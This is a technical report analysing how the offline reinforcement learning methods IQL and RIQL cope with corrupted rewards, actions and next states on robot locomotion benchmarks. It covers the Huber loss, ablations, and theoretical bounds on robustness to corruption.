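Corrupted rewards, like corrupted next states, affect only the target. IQL tolerates random rewards well, but it does not tolerate corrupted next states. In the main tests by Yang and colleagues, IQL's average score is lower with corrupted next states than with any other kind of corruption, whether the corruption is random or adversarial. The table gives the scores on the medium-replay data at a corruption rate of 30% and ε = 1, in the order HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper. The averages were calculated for this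 report.

| Method | Random | Average | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIQL | 43.1, 78.2, 51.5 | 57.6 | 35.8, 60.6, 65.7 | 54.0 |
| SQL | 35.5, 15.3, 24.3 | 25.0 | 10.4, 2.7, 18.9 | 10.7 |
| BC | 35.8, 16.0, 19.5 | 23.8 | 35.8, 16.0, 19.5 | 23.8 |
| IQL | 36.7, 17.7, 1.3 | 18.6 | 26.7, −0.1, 1.3 | 9.3 |
| CQL | 29.2, −0.2, 0.8 | 9.9 | −1.6, 3.9, 0.6 | 1.0 |
| MSG | 1.7, 7.4, 12.4 | 7.2 | −1.5, 0.1, 0.6 | −0.3 |
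| EDAC | 1.5, −0.1, 0.8 | 0.7 | −1.3, 4.3, 0.6 | 1.2 |

With random noise, IQL scores within two points of BC on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, so learning values barely helped. On Hopper, IQL scores 1.3 against BC's 19.5, so the learned values lowered its score.

The collapse does not occur on every dataset. Under the same random noise, IQL scores 80.4, 100.3 and 69.7 on the medium-expert data, an average of 83.5 compared with 70.1 for BC (own arithmetic). Corrupted observations hurt IQL more than corrupted next states on those data. Yang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

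### Values at states that never occurred

The V-loss trains V only at recorded states s. A false ŝ' usually differs from all of them, because the random rule shifts each reading separately without preserving the correlations between readings. In the earlier example of two joint angles with a correlation of 0.91, the difference between the angles has a standard deviation of 0.42 in true states, and the noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.82. A typical error in the difference is therefore about two of its true standard deviations, and the largest possible error is 4.7 (own arithmetic). V has to extrapolate at these false states, and nothing in the data corrects its output there.

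The error then feeds back. A false reward is a fixed number between −30 and 30, while V(ŝ') changes as V changes. Suppose that every step earns a reward of 3, so that the true value is 300, and that V at a false next state is always k times V at the true one. With 30% of next states false, the values settle where

V = 3 + 0.99 × (0.7V + 0.3kV).

With k = 1 this gives 300. With k = 0.9 it gives only 76, because the false records effectively lower the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.96. A reward a hundred steps away then counts for under 2% of an immediate one instead of 37%. If k exceeds 1.034, the equation has no positive solution and the values grow without limit (own arithmetic). Real errors differ from state to state and partly cancel, so this exaggerates the danger, but it shows that even a small bias at false states can greatly distort the values when every backup passes it on.

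Errors in the values affect the policy mainly when they differ between records, because the weights depend on differences. With k = 0.9 and the values settled at 76, a false record's target lies about 7.5 below that of a true record with the same state and action. If the Q-network fitted only a tenth of that gap and V(s) stayed the same, the false record's weight would fall by a factor of about 9 at β = 3 (own arithmetic). Where V(ŝ') is too high, the weight rises, up to the cap of 100.

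As with false rewards, weights that depend on random noise would turn IQL into something like behaviour cloning on fewer records. That fits the scores for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but it doesn't explain the Hopper score, where IQL does much worse than cloning.

### Heavy-tailed targets

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in the 2,048 targets mentioned earlier, collected after three million training steps. They measured how heavy the tails were using kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, whatever its width.

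Kurtosis is more sensitive to rare extremes than to frequent errors. If 30% of targets had one wrong value and 70% had the right one, the kurtosis would be only 1.8, below that of a normal distribution. If 1% had the wrong value, it would be 98 (own arithmetic). So a high kurtosis at a corruption rate of 30% suggests that most false next states change the target modestly and a few change it enormously. This is plausible for a network that extrapolates, since its errors depend on where each false state lies.

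On Hopper and Walker2d, the kurtosis was far higher with corrupted next states than with clean data or corrupted rewards, and returns were generally lower where kurtosis was higher. This correlation comes from only a few datasets. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the targets came from networks at the end of training. If the values had already diverged for some other reason, the targets would probably have looked heavy-tailed too.

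Yang and colleagues obtained better evidence by changing only the loss. With a squared loss, each record's influence on Q is proportional to its error, so one target that is wrong by 300 has as much influence as a hundred targets wrong by 3. When they replaced IQL's squared loss with the Huber loss, which limits this influence, performance under next-state corruption improved markedly. Extreme targets therefore cause a good part of the damage.

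Their learning curves also show many rival algorithms getting worse as training continues. Yang and colleagues suggest that backups accumulate errors along a run, which is consistent with the feedback described above.

### How the minimum drags values down

IQL uses the smaller of two Q-functions to train V and to weight the policy's examples. To test this safeguard, Yang and colleagues ran IQL on Hopper and Walker2d with a single Q-function. This version did notably worse than ordinary IQL under most kinds of corruption, but better when the next states were corrupted. During training on Hopper, the average Q-value fell towards large negative values with two functions, while the single function learned an average and its values did not fall this way.

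With independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, the minimum lowers each estimate by 0.56σ on average, as worked out earlier. One such reduction is harmless, and it is useful against a record on which the functions disagree. But V passes its reduction to the target for Q, Q passes it to V at the previous state, and the total can reach 1/(1 − γ) = 100 times the original amount. With a reward of 3 per step, the values settle at

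V = (3 − 0.56σ) / 0.01,

which is 300 if the two functions agree, 0 at σ = 5.3 and about −260 at σ = 10. A disagreement of less than 2% of the true value is thus enough to wipe it out (own arithmetic).

Beyond that point the values can keep falling on their own. Networks tend to make larger absolute errors on larger numbers, so suppose σ is a fixed share of the size of Q. Once Q is negative, taking the minimum makes it more negative, which increases the disagreement and so the next reduction. If σ exceeds 1.8% of the size of Q, each backup adds more to that size than the 1% the discount removes, and the values never settle (own arithmetic).

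Two things reduce this effect in practice. The errors of the two Q-functions are not independent, so the minimum lowers the estimate by less than 0.56σ. The expectile also raises V, and at τ = 0.7 this would cancel about half of the reduction if the errors were independent across records (own arithmetic). On clean data these effects apparently keep the values stable. Heavy-tailed targets disturb the balance because a few extreme records can pull the two functions far apart.

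A collapse in the values could also explain why IQL does worse than BC on Hopper. While Q is falling, V lags behind it and so tends to stay higher. The advantage Q − V would then be negative for most records, and at β = 3 an advantage of −5 gives a weight of about 3 in ten million (own arithmetic). The policy would receive almost no training signal from the records that BC learns from. This is a guess, since Yang and colleagues do not report the weights.

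The minimum is probably not harmful by itself, since restoring it in RIQL reduced performance less under next-state corruption than under observation or action corruption. RIQL still used its Huber loss in that test, and the loss seems to have removed most of what the minimum would otherwise have amplified.

The full method replaces the minimum with a low quantile of several Q-functions. On Hopper, where IQL had collapsed, it uses five Q-functions and α = 0.5 under both random and adversarial corruption. That setting selects the median, which leaves no pessimism.

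### The Huber loss

The Huber loss treats small errors like a squared loss and large ones like an absolute loss. For an error x = r + γV(s') − Q(s, a) and a threshold δ, Yang and colleagues define it as

l(x) = x² / (2δ) if |x| ≤ δ,

l(x) = |x| − δ/2 if |x| > δ.

The slope of the loss determines how strongly a record influences the update to Q. For an error x, the slope is x/δ inside the threshold δ and has magnitude 1 outside it. If δ is at most 10, a target that is wrong by 1,000 therefore has no more influence than one that is wrong by 10.

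Suppose ten records have nearly the same state and action. Seven have the correct target of 10, and three have false next states that give a target of −100. The squared loss fits Q to the mean, which is −23. The Huber loss with δ = 1 limits the pull of each false record to 1, so the three together pull Q down by 3, while the seven correct records pull it up by 7 × (10 − Q). These balance when Q is about 9.6. The table shows how the estimate depends on δ and on how wrong the false targets are (own arithmetic).

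| Loss | False targets at −100 | False targets at −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Huber, δ = 0.1 | 9.96 | 9.96 |
| Huber, δ = 1 | 9.57 | 9.57 |
| Huber, δ = 3 | 8.71 | 8.71 |
| Huber, δ = 30 | −2.86 | −2.86 |
| Huber, δ = 100 | −23 | −32.9 |
| Squared | −23 | −293 |

The protection fails when false records are the majority. If six of the ten targets were −100, the Huber estimate at δ = 1 would be −99.3. With 30% of the records altered at random, about 5% of groups of ten would contain six or more false ones (own arithmetic). A network smooths over many more than ten records, so this should seldom matter in well-covered regions but could matter at the edges of the data.

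The Huber loss can also give misleading values when the unusual outcomes are real. If the action truly led to a fall three times in ten, its correct value would be −23, but the Huber estimate would be 9.6 because the loss treats rare disasters and false records the same way. Tests on the D4RL robots hardly reveal this weakness, because their simulators are deterministic and the same action in the same state always has the same result.

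Reinforcement learning methods, particularly deep Q-networks, used the Huber loss before RIQL did. Yang and colleagues note that Ceron and Castro had found it no better than a squared loss on MinAtar, a set of small Atari-like games. Like observation normalisation, the Huber loss brought little benefit on clean data but helped on corrupted data.

### What the lemma guarantees

Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the Huber loss. They hold V fixed and write each target as its correct value plus a noise term,

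r + γV(s') = r(s, a) + γE[V(s̃)] + noise,

where E[V(s̃)] is the average of V over the next states that the real environment would produce. They assume that the noise averages zero, and that the average of |noise| to the power 1 + ν is finite for some ν > 0. This allows noise with infinite variance, which rules out the usual guarantees for a squared loss. Under these assumptions, their lemma says that the Huber estimate of Q differs from its correct value by at most a constant times

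N^(−min{ν/(1+ν), 1/2}),

where N is the size of the dataset. The error therefore goes to zero as the dataset grows.

The bound shrinks more slowly with more data as the tails get heavier. If the noise has finite variance (ν = 1), the bound is proportional to 1/√N, and halving it takes four times as much data. At ν = 0.5 it takes eight times as much, and at ν = 0.1 about 2,000 times (my calculation).

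The proof applies Sun, Zhou and Fan's theorem on linear regression, with a separate coefficient for each state-action pair. This in effect treats Q as a table, whereas IQL's network has to generalise across continuous states that rarely repeat. The lemma also covers only a single regression step with V fixed, so it leaves out the feedback between V and Q, which is where the collapse takes place.

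The assumption of zero-mean noise is the weakest point. An attacker can easily break it. The adversarial rule that Yang and colleagues use does so by design, because it searches for the next state with the lowest value, so its errors are mostly negative. Random noise probably breaks the assumption too, because a random change to a good posture is more likely to make it worse than better.

In the example with ten records, the errors average −33, so the noise is not centred on zero, and an estimator that recovered the mean of the targets would return −23. The Huber loss with δ = 1 helps because it does not recover that mean, and it would still return 9.6 for a million records in the same proportions. For the estimate to converge to the mean under lopsided noise, δ would have to grow with the dataset. The borrowed theorem does require a "proper" δ, but Yang and colleagues train with fixed values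 between 0.1 and 3. The lemma therefore describes convergence to the mean, whereas the benefit in the experiments seems to come from limiting each record's influence.

*Online Estimation and Inference for Robust Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also adjusts the threshold over time, but for the related problem of estimating the value of a fixed policy from a stream of data. It replaces the squared loss with a smoothed Huber loss and tolerates heavy-tailed rewards, as well as outliers that an adversary chooses in response to the run so far. The method covers corrupted rewards but not corrupted next states, and it does not improve the policy.

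### RIQL's scores

With random next-state corruption, RIQL scores 43.1 on HalfCheetah, 78.2 on Walker2d and 51.5 on Hopper, compared with 36.7, 17.7 and 1.3 for IQL. RIQL's advantage is larger when next states are corrupted than when any other element is. The gain on Hopper is the most striking, but Hopper is also the only robot on which Decision Transformer beats RIQL, scoring 65.2. Yang and colleagues also doubled the scale of the corruption on two robots.

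| Corruption of 30% of next states | IQL, Walker2d | IQL, Hopper | RIQL, Walker2d | RIQL, Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ε = 1 | 17.7 | 1.3 | 78.2 | 51.5 |
| Random, ε = 2 | 12.0 | 0.9 | 77.8 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial, ε = 1 | −0.1 | 1.3 | 60.6 | 65.7 |
| Adversarial, ε = 2 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 66.0 | 29.9 |

Doubling the random noise lowers RIQL's score by 0.4 points on Walker2d and 5.7 on Hopper. A loss that limits each record's influence should behave this way, since a false target's influence stops growing once its error is large. The adversarial rule breaks the lemma's assumption, yet at ε = 1 RIQL loses little under it and scores higher on Hopper than with random noise. The spread between seeds in these adversarial runs is wide, at 21 points or more on both Walker2d and Hopper.

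On Hopper, the adversarial rule at ε = 2 cuts RIQL's score by more than half, to 29.9 ± 1.5, possibly because it moves the false states in similar directions and many of them then lead to similarly low targets. The Huber loss handles scattered errors better than errors in the same direction. A larger ε might also move more of the false states into the region where V is low, but Yang and colleagues report no target distributions at this scale.

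All these scores also reflect separate tuning for each robot and kind of corruption. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* corrupts next states in its offline data with the same random rule, and also corrupts next states while its agent trains online.

### What δ means in the reported settings

Reproducing these results requires choosing δ, which the paper by Yang and colleagues describes in two contradictory ways. In the printed formula, δ is the error at which the loss changes from squared to absolute, so a small δ makes the loss absolute for nearly every error and a large δ makes it squared for most. According to the appendix on hyperparameters, however, the boundary moves far from the origin as δ approaches 0, so that the loss resembles a squared loss, and a larger δ brings it closer to an absolute loss.

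The experiments agree better with the appendix. In a test with all four elements corrupted, δ = 0.1 gave the results closest to plain IQL, which uses a squared loss. Yang and colleagues also found δ = 0.1 generally best for corrupted states and actions, where the Huber loss helps least, and δ = 1 generally best for corrupted next states. Under the printed formula, these settings would give the strongest protection against extreme targets to the cases that need it least. They make sense if the reported δ is inversely related to the threshold in the formula. For example, if the threshold is 1/δ, δ = 0.1 would mean a threshold of 10, and δ = 3 a threshold of 0.33 (own arithmetic).

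A result from Yang, Wang and colleagues, who introduced TRACER, points the same way. They use the same formula as RIQL's loss, with κ in place of δ. For Hopper with random next-state corruption, they report needing a low κ, which gives an absolute loss for large errors. RIQL's tables list δ = 1 for the same setting, higher than the 0.1 listed for Hopper with false states or actions. Unless raising RIQL's δ has the same effect as lowering κ, the two papers do not agree that false next states call for an absolute loss.

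The instructions that Yang and colleagues published with their code give default values for the corruption rate and scale but do not define δ, so the definition has to come from the loss function in the code. One could test this by setting δ = 0.1 and comparing the gradients for errors of 1 and 2. If the gradients are equal, the code follows the printed formula. If the second is twice the first, the loss is still squared at those errors, as the appendix describes. The difference matters most when copying a single value from the tables into a different implementation, because δ = 0.1 could mean either the strongest protection or almost none.

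## Which part of IQL protects it: the ablation and the theorem

IQL trains its value functions with expectile regression and its policy with weighted imitation. Either could explain why corrupted data hurts its performance less than that of competing methods. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the imitation, based on a theorem about it and an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces parts of a method to see which ones matter.

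### Four versions of IQL

The ablation used Hopper and Walker2d with mixed corruption, which alters each of the four data elements in a separately drawn random 10% of the records, at ε = 1. About 34% of the records therefore had at least one corrupted element (own arithmetic).

| Version | Value learning | Policy learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IQL | Expectile regression, τ = 0.7 | Weighted imitation | Best of the four |
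| τ = 0.5 | V is the plain average of Q over recorded actions | Weighted imitation | Lower |
| No expectile regression | No V; the target is r + γQ(s', π(s')) | Weighted imitation, with weight exp(Q(s, a) − Q(s, π(s))) | Lower |
| Q-gradient policy | Expectile regression | Moves π(s) towards higher Q(s, π(s)) | Nearly zero, far below BC |

Yang and colleagues conclude that expectile regression improves performance but is not the key to robustness. They attribute the robustness mainly to the supervised policy step, in which the policy learns by imitating recorded actions.

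The finding about expectile regression may not extend beyond these robots. With τ = 0.5, IQL is nearly the same as Onestep RL. Onestep RL almost matches IQL on clean locomotion data but falls far behind in Ant Maze. Removing the expectile therefore could not have lowered scores much on Hopper and Walker2d, and the ablation did not include a maze.

The version without expectile regression is more informative. Its targets all contain Q(s', π(s')), the estimated value of an action that the dataset probably does not contain for s'. Kostrikov and colleagues designed IQL to avoid such targets, yet this version did not collapse, so keeping unseen actions out of the Q-targets cannot be what kept IQL from collapsing in this test. This version probably held up because π was still trained by imitation, which kept π(s') close to recorded actions, where Q had been trained. It also changed the weights,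 which as printed do not include β, so its lower score may not come only from removing expectile regression.

### Why the Q-gradient version fails

The version that scored nearly zero drops supervised learning of the policy, chooses actions using Q-values for unseen actions, and has no term that keeps the policy near the data. The ablation cannot show which of these differences from IQL caused the low score.

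In the two-action state used earlier, the recorded actions −1 and +1 have Q-values of 0 and 1. The data don't determine Q beyond +1. If the network continues the upward line, the gradient pushes the policy to +2 or to the limit of the allowed range, regardless of how good such an action really is. Weighted imitation with β = 3 outputs 0.905. If corruption swapped the two Q-values, it would output −0.905, which is a bad action but still lies between the two recorded ones (own arithmetic).

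EDAC and CQL also train policies that follow Q, but they lower Q for unseen actions during training. IQL's value losses contain no such correction because its policy step doesn't require one. The ablation therefore combined a policy step that requires pessimism with value functions that have none. That combination would probably fail on clean data too, because the policy would learn to choose actions whose values are overestimated, a problem Fujimoto, Meger and Precup described for offline agents in general. Yang and colleagues describe the ablation only under mixed corruption, so the collapse may have little to do with corruption.

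In the paper's other tests under mixed corruption, CQL nearly matched IQL at corruption rates of 10% and 20%, although CQL trains its policy to choose actions with high Q-values instead of imitating recorded actions. This also suggests that a policy needs something to keep it close to the data, and that weighted imitation is one way to do that.

A cleaner ablation would keep IQL's value functions and train the policy on Q's gradient plus an ordinary imitation term. The policy would then use Q's values at unseen actions, while the imitation term kept it close to the data. If it did as well as weighted imitation on corrupted data, that would mean staying close to the data is what protects IQL. If it did far worse, the case for weighted imitation would be much stronger.

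Mixed corruption also hides differences between the elements. For instance, EDAC did better than IQL when only actions were randomly corrupted. The supervised step helps against false rewards but is directly exposed to false actions, and an overall score for all four elements cannot show this difference.

### SQL has the same design and a different weakness

Sparse Q-learning (SQL) offers a second test because it shares both features that might protect IQL. It computes its targets from recorded actions, and Yang and colleagues class it with IQL as a weighted-imitation method. *AlignIQL* (2024) describes SQL as a reinterpretation of IQL within the implicit value regularisation framework. The table compares the two methods' average scores over the three robots, with 30% of records corrupted at ε = 1 (own calculation from the published scores).

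| Altered element | Medium-replay, random: IQL / SQL | Medium-replay, adversarial: IQL / SQL | Medium-expert, random: IQL / SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 33.5 / 3.3 | 34.4 / 6.1 | 55.1 / 16.4 |
| Action | 63.3 / 64.1 | 31.0 / 31.3 | 93.0 / 86.2 |
| Reward | 59.1 / 42.6 | 57.8 / 59.6 | 94.2 / 96.1 |
| Next state | 18.6 / 25.0 | 9.3 / 10.7 | 83.5 / 82.5 |

Except when states are corrupted, IQL and SQL differ by more than 10 points in only one comparison, random reward corruption on medium-replay data. Averaged over corrupted actions, rewards and next states on those data, IQL scores 47.0 and SQL 43.9 under random corruption, and 32.7 and 33.9 under adversarial corruption (own arithmetic). The two methods share a general design and respond similarly to corrupted actions and next states, and mostly to corrupted rewards as well, which supports the view that the shared design matters for those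 elements.

The pattern does not hold for corrupted observations on either kind of data. When observations in medium-replay data are randomly corrupted, SQL does far worse than behaviour cloning, which averages 21.5. If weighted imitation were enough to protect against corrupted observations, SQL should do about as well as IQL.

The cause must be something IQL and SQL do differently, such as how they fit V or how they turn advantages into weights. Yang and colleagues did not run either method with the other's value functions, so their results do not show which difference matters.

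### What weighted imitation costs on clean data

Weighted imitation may be a source of robustness, but it can lower performance on clean data. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* trained several kinds of policy from the same value functions, in 15,488 runs on clean data. The main alternative to weighted imitation was the method mentioned earlier, which follows Q's gradient with an added imitation term. It did at least as well in 15 of 16 settings. The ablation above did not include this combination.

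The gap depends heavily on the data. With IQL's value functions, weighted imitation scored 53 on Hopper and 73 on Walker2d, the two robots used in the ablation, compared with 52 and 81 for the alternative. On two datasets collected by exploratory policies, it scored 99 against 191 for a walker and 71 against 101 for a cheetah.

These results also show that a policy can follow IQL's Q on unseen actions without collapsing, as long as an imitation term keeps it near the data. They come from clean data, so they do not show how well that policy would perform with corrupted data.

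The study gives three reasons for the gap, all relevant to corruption. The first is that weighted imitation can only blend recorded actions, whereas a policy that follows Q can improve on all of them. This restriction limits improvement on clean data, but on corrupted data it also limits how far a false value can lead the policy.

The second is that a few records with high advantages can dominate the training. With β = 3, the value Yang and colleagues use throughout, the policy overfitted severely on a maze task with only 100,000 records. Unequal weights reduce the effective share of the records, estimated as the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight. If corruption adds normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to the advantages, this share is about 0.01% without a cap on the weights and about 18% with the standard cap of 100. With the cap,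 the share stays above about 13% at any noise level (own arithmetic). The cap may therefore do much to keep IQL close to behaviour cloning when its values are useless, but the ablation did not vary it.

Third, every weight is positive, so the loss raises the probability of every recorded action, including bad ones. A flexible network that sees each state only once can memorise all the actions, whatever their weights, which amounts to behaviour cloning. Such a policy makes poor use of Q, but errors in Q also do it little harm.

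The experiments support this reading. They varied the amount of data used to train the value functions separately from the amount used to train the policy. On a large maze task, the performance of weighted imitation depended mainly on the amount of policy data at every β tested, and more value data made less difference. If better values help weighted imitation only a little, worse values should also do little harm, though the study did not test this on corrupted data.

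### The policy that IQL imitates

The theorem of Yang and colleagues concerns only the policy step. It takes for granted that training has already found V*, the value function of the best policy that the data support. With correct data, weighted imitation then aims at the policy

π_E(a|s) ∝ π_μ(a|s) · exp(β(r + γE[V*(s')] − V*(s))).

Here π_μ(a|s) is the probability that the data-collecting policy takes action a in state s, E averages over the next states the environment produces, and ∝ means the products are rescaled to add up to 1. (The paper omits γ from the reward-plus-next-value term, apparently by mistake.) The target π_E therefore starts from the data-collecting policy's probabilities and raises those of actions with a high advantage.

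With corrupted data, IQL's target policy becomes π̃_E. Its formula replaces π_μ with π_D, the frequency of each action in the corrupted dataset, and replaces the true rewards and next states with the corrupted ones. It still uses the correct V*.

Two numbers measure the damage to record i. The first, ζ_i, is the largest error that the false reward and next state could cause in r + γE[V(s')], for any function V with values between 0 and R_max/(1−γ), where R_max is the largest reward. The second, ζ'_i, is the largest factor by which corruption has made any action in that state more or less frequent. The total corruption is

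ζ = Σ (2ζ_i + log ζ'_i),

which is 0 if nothing has changed, since then ζ_i = 0 and ζ'_i = 1. The logarithm makes changes in frequency cheap. An action that became 1,000 times rarer adds only 6.9 (own arithmetic).

The last assumption, about coverage, is that for some constant M, neither target policy visits any state-action pair more than M times as often as that pair occurs in the policy's own dataset. M is at least 1, and equals 1 only if each policy visits every pair exactly as often as it occurs in that policy's dataset.

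### The bound and its proof

With β = 1, the theorem limits how much worse IQL does when it learns from the corrupted data than when it learns from the clean data. Writing V(π) for the expected return of a policy π, and π_IQL and π̃_IQL for the policies that IQL learns from clean and corrupted data,

V(π_IQL) − V(π̃_IQL) ≤ √(2M) · R_max/(1−γ)² · (√e₁ + √e₂) + 2R_max/(1−γ)² · √(Mζ/N).

N is the number of records. The numbers e₁ and e₂ measure how far the learned policies are from their targets, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is 0 when they are equal.

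The proof splits the total loss into three differences: between the clean-data policy and its target π_E, between the two targets π_E and π̃_E, and between π̃_E and the policy learned from the corrupted data. The first and last are ordinary imitation errors, which give the terms with e₁ and e₂ and usually shrink as the dataset grows.

The middle part contains the effect of corruption, and Yang and colleagues bound it in four steps.

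1. A standard result, the performance difference lemma, expresses the difference between two policies' returns through their different choices in the states they visit. Since no action's value exceeds R_max/(1−γ), the loss is at most R_max/(1−γ)² times the average distance between the two policies' action probabilities.
2. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the square root of twice the KL divergence.
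3. The coverage assumption replaces an average over the states that the policy visits with an average over the dataset, at the price of a factor M.
4. In record i, the ratio between the two targets' probabilities for the recorded action is at most (ζ'_i)² · exp(2βζ_i). Taking logarithms and adding up the records gives a bound proportional to ζ.

The last step of the proof is the loosest. In the two-action state with β = 1, if corruption raises the worse action's Q from 0 to 0.5, the target's probability for the better action falls from 0.73 to 0.62, a KL divergence of 0.028. The proof's bound is 2 × 0.5 = 1, about 36 times as large (own arithmetic).

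### How small the corruption must be

The bound is informative only if it is smaller than the largest possible loss, R_max/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, that loss is 100, while the factor in front of the square root is 20,000. The corruption term is therefore below 100 only if Mζ/N is below 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The next table shows the size of the corruption term in the most favourable case, M = 1 (own arithmetic).

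| Corruption | ζ/N | Corruption term | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reward wrong by one millionth | 0.000002 | 28 | 100 |
| 12 rewards in a million wrong by 1 | 0.000024 | 98 | 100 |
| In every state, 30% of the records of one of two equally common actions relabelled as the other | 0.36 | 11,900 | 100 |
| 30% of rewards flipped from 1 to −1 | 1.2 | 21,900 | 100 |
| 30% of next states altered | 59 | 154,000 | 100 |

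An error of one millionth in every reward can change the return of any fixed policy by at most 0.0001, but the bound allows for a loss of 28. At the 30% corruption rate used in the experiments, the bound allows for losses hundreds of times greater than any possible loss. It therefore cannot explain why IQL still scored 65 or 70 with 30% of its rewards corrupted.

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the corruption term goes to zero as N grows, provided ζ grows more slowly than N. At a fixed corruption rate, which their own experiments use, ζ grows in proportion to N, so collecting more data does not shrink the term. Slower growth in ζ fits a dataset with a limited number of bad records, or one in which errors become rarer as collection improves.

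The last row of the table follows from how the theorem measures next-state errors. Its ζ_i uses the worst-case function V, and in a deterministic simulator some V gives 0 to the true next state and the maximum to the false one, however close together they are. Any change to s', harmless or ruinous, therefore counts as the full 99 (own arithmetic). Yang and colleagues note that heavy-tailed targets raise the ζ_i and make the bound very loose, which agrees with their finding that next-state corruption does the most damage.

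### The assumption that V* is already correct

The larger problem with next states is that the theorem starts from the correct V*. In the Hopper tests, false next states drove IQL's Q-values towards large negative numbers, and V learns from Q. The theorem lets corruption affect only the reward and next state used to compute a record's advantage. It excludes the feedback that makes errors grow from one update to the next, so it doesn't cover the damage that ruins IQL on Hopper.

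Yang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that IQL recovers V* from corrupted data if the dataset is infinite, τ approaches 1 and the Huber loss handles heavy-tailed targets. Their argument builds on Kostrikov and colleagues' proof for clean data. However, standard IQL uses a squared loss, and the experiments set τ to 0.7. The argument also requires the errors in the targets to average zero. The adversarial rule violates this condition, and the random one probably does too. The argument therefore supports an idealised RIQL better than it supports the IQL in the theorem's title.

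The theorem is also hard to apply to continuous states and actions. In the robot datasets nearly every state occurs once, so π_D gives all the probability to the one recorded action. The ratio ζ'_i is then infinite even on clean data. M is infinite too, because a policy that visits any unrecorded pair visits it infinitely more often than the dataset does. False observations fit the definitions least well, since π_μ describes what the data-collecting policy does in a state, and that policy may never have reached the false state. Taken literally, the theorem covers problems with a finite number of states and actions and many records of each.

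The coverage constant M matters even there. The imitation errors e₁ and e₂ measure how well the policy copies its target in the dataset's states, but its return depends on the states it visits when it acts. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* examined this by letting trained IQL agents continue to learn online in six tasks. In many of them, the policy's error stayed flat in the dataset's states and fell only in the states it visited, and performance followed the error in the visited states. M connects the dataset's states to the visited ones, so if it is large, a small imitation error guarantees little about the return.

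### What the theorem does establish

The theorem shows that weighted imitation is stable if the values are correct and the dataset covers what the policies do: the upper bound on the policy's performance loss shrinks to zero as the corruption does. The bound combines every kind of corruption into a single sum, ζ, and no record has to be identified as false.

For a general β, the sum in the proof contains 2βζ_i in place of 2ζ_i, so the part that comes from rewards and next states grows with β. At β = 0, which is behaviour cloning (BC), that part disappears and only the changes in action frequencies remain (own derivation from the proof). This matches the scores, in which BC loses nothing to false rewards or next states. A larger β lets the policy gain more from good values but also lets bad values harm it more.

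The theorem has no counterpart for other methods and gives no lower bound on the losses of EDAC or CQL, so it cannot show that weighted imitation is more robust than pessimism. It compares IQL trained on corrupted data with IQL trained on clean data, so a small loss may mean only that IQL did not do well on the clean data.

### A gap that no algorithm can close

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how well any algorithm could do against the worst corruption. Their attacker may inspect the dataset and replace a share ε of the records (called c elsewhere in this report) with anything. They studied environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, over runs of H steps. This includes environments described by a table with one entry per state-action pair, where d is the number of pairs.

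Provably, no algorithm can guarantee a policy whose gap to the best one is smaller than a constant times dHε. This limit holds even if the attacker changes only rewards, and even if the learner chooses in advance how to spread its data over states and actions.

For example, suppose there are 100 state-action pairs, so the rarest has at most 1% of the records. An attacker who controls 0.1% of the dataset can falsify a tenth of that pair's records, which is enough to raise its average reward by 0.1. If another pair is truly better by 0.05, it now looks worse by 0.05 in the data. The learner cannot tell whether the rare pair's records are false or true, so whichever it assumes, it will be wrong in one of the two cases. Over 1,000 steps, the mistake reduces the total reward by 50 out of a possible 1,000 (own arithmetic).

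More data do not help, because the number of records the attacker can corrupt grows in proportion to the dataset. With ε = 0.3 and four or more pairs, the attacker can falsify every record of the rarest pair, which makes up at most a quarter of the data (own arithmetic). In the worst case, then, nothing can be learned reliably at the corruption rate Yang and colleagues use. IQL does well at that rate because their random rule picks records without regard to their content, so about 70% of the entries remain true in every well-covered part of the data.

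### Trusting the data or the habit

Zhang and colleagues also prove that without full coverage no algorithm can do well on both clean and corrupted data unless it knows how much of the data is false. In their proof, an algorithm must choose between two actions. The first appears in only 1% of the dataset's records, always with a reward of 1, and the second appears in the rest, with an average reward of 0.5. The same dataset would result whether the data are true and the first action is better, or an attacker has changed all of the first action's rewards from 0 to 1 and the second is better.

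A policy trained by weighted imitation acts the same way in both cases, and β determines which case that behavior suits. The table shows its expected reward without the cap on the weights (own calculation).

| Policy | Probability of the rare action | Reward if the data are true | Reward if they are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (β = 0) | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| Weighted imitation, β = 3 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
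| Weighted imitation, β = 10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Always the action with the higher recorded reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At β = 3, weighted imitation mostly copies the action frequencies in the dataset, so the attack barely affects it, but it also gains little from a rare good action. It is robust here because the second action happens to be more common in the dataset. If the attacker had instead inflated the reward of a bad action that most records contain, copying those frequencies would have favoured the bad action.

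This also explains why the two theorems do not conflict. Zhang and colleagues measure the distance to the best policy, while Yang and colleagues measure the distance to the policy IQL would have learned from clean data. In the example with false data, IQL at β = 3 loses only about 0.02 compared with the policy it learns from clean data, since that policy also takes the second action almost always. With true data, it falls 0.48 short of the best choice.

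### Tighter guarantees for other methods

When the data cover everything, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm comes close to their lower limit. It estimates values by robust regression, which limits the influence of false records. Its loss from corruption grows in proportion to ε, and it does not need to be given ε. When the data cover only the comparison policy, the algorithm also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, must be given ε, and has a loss that grows with √ε.

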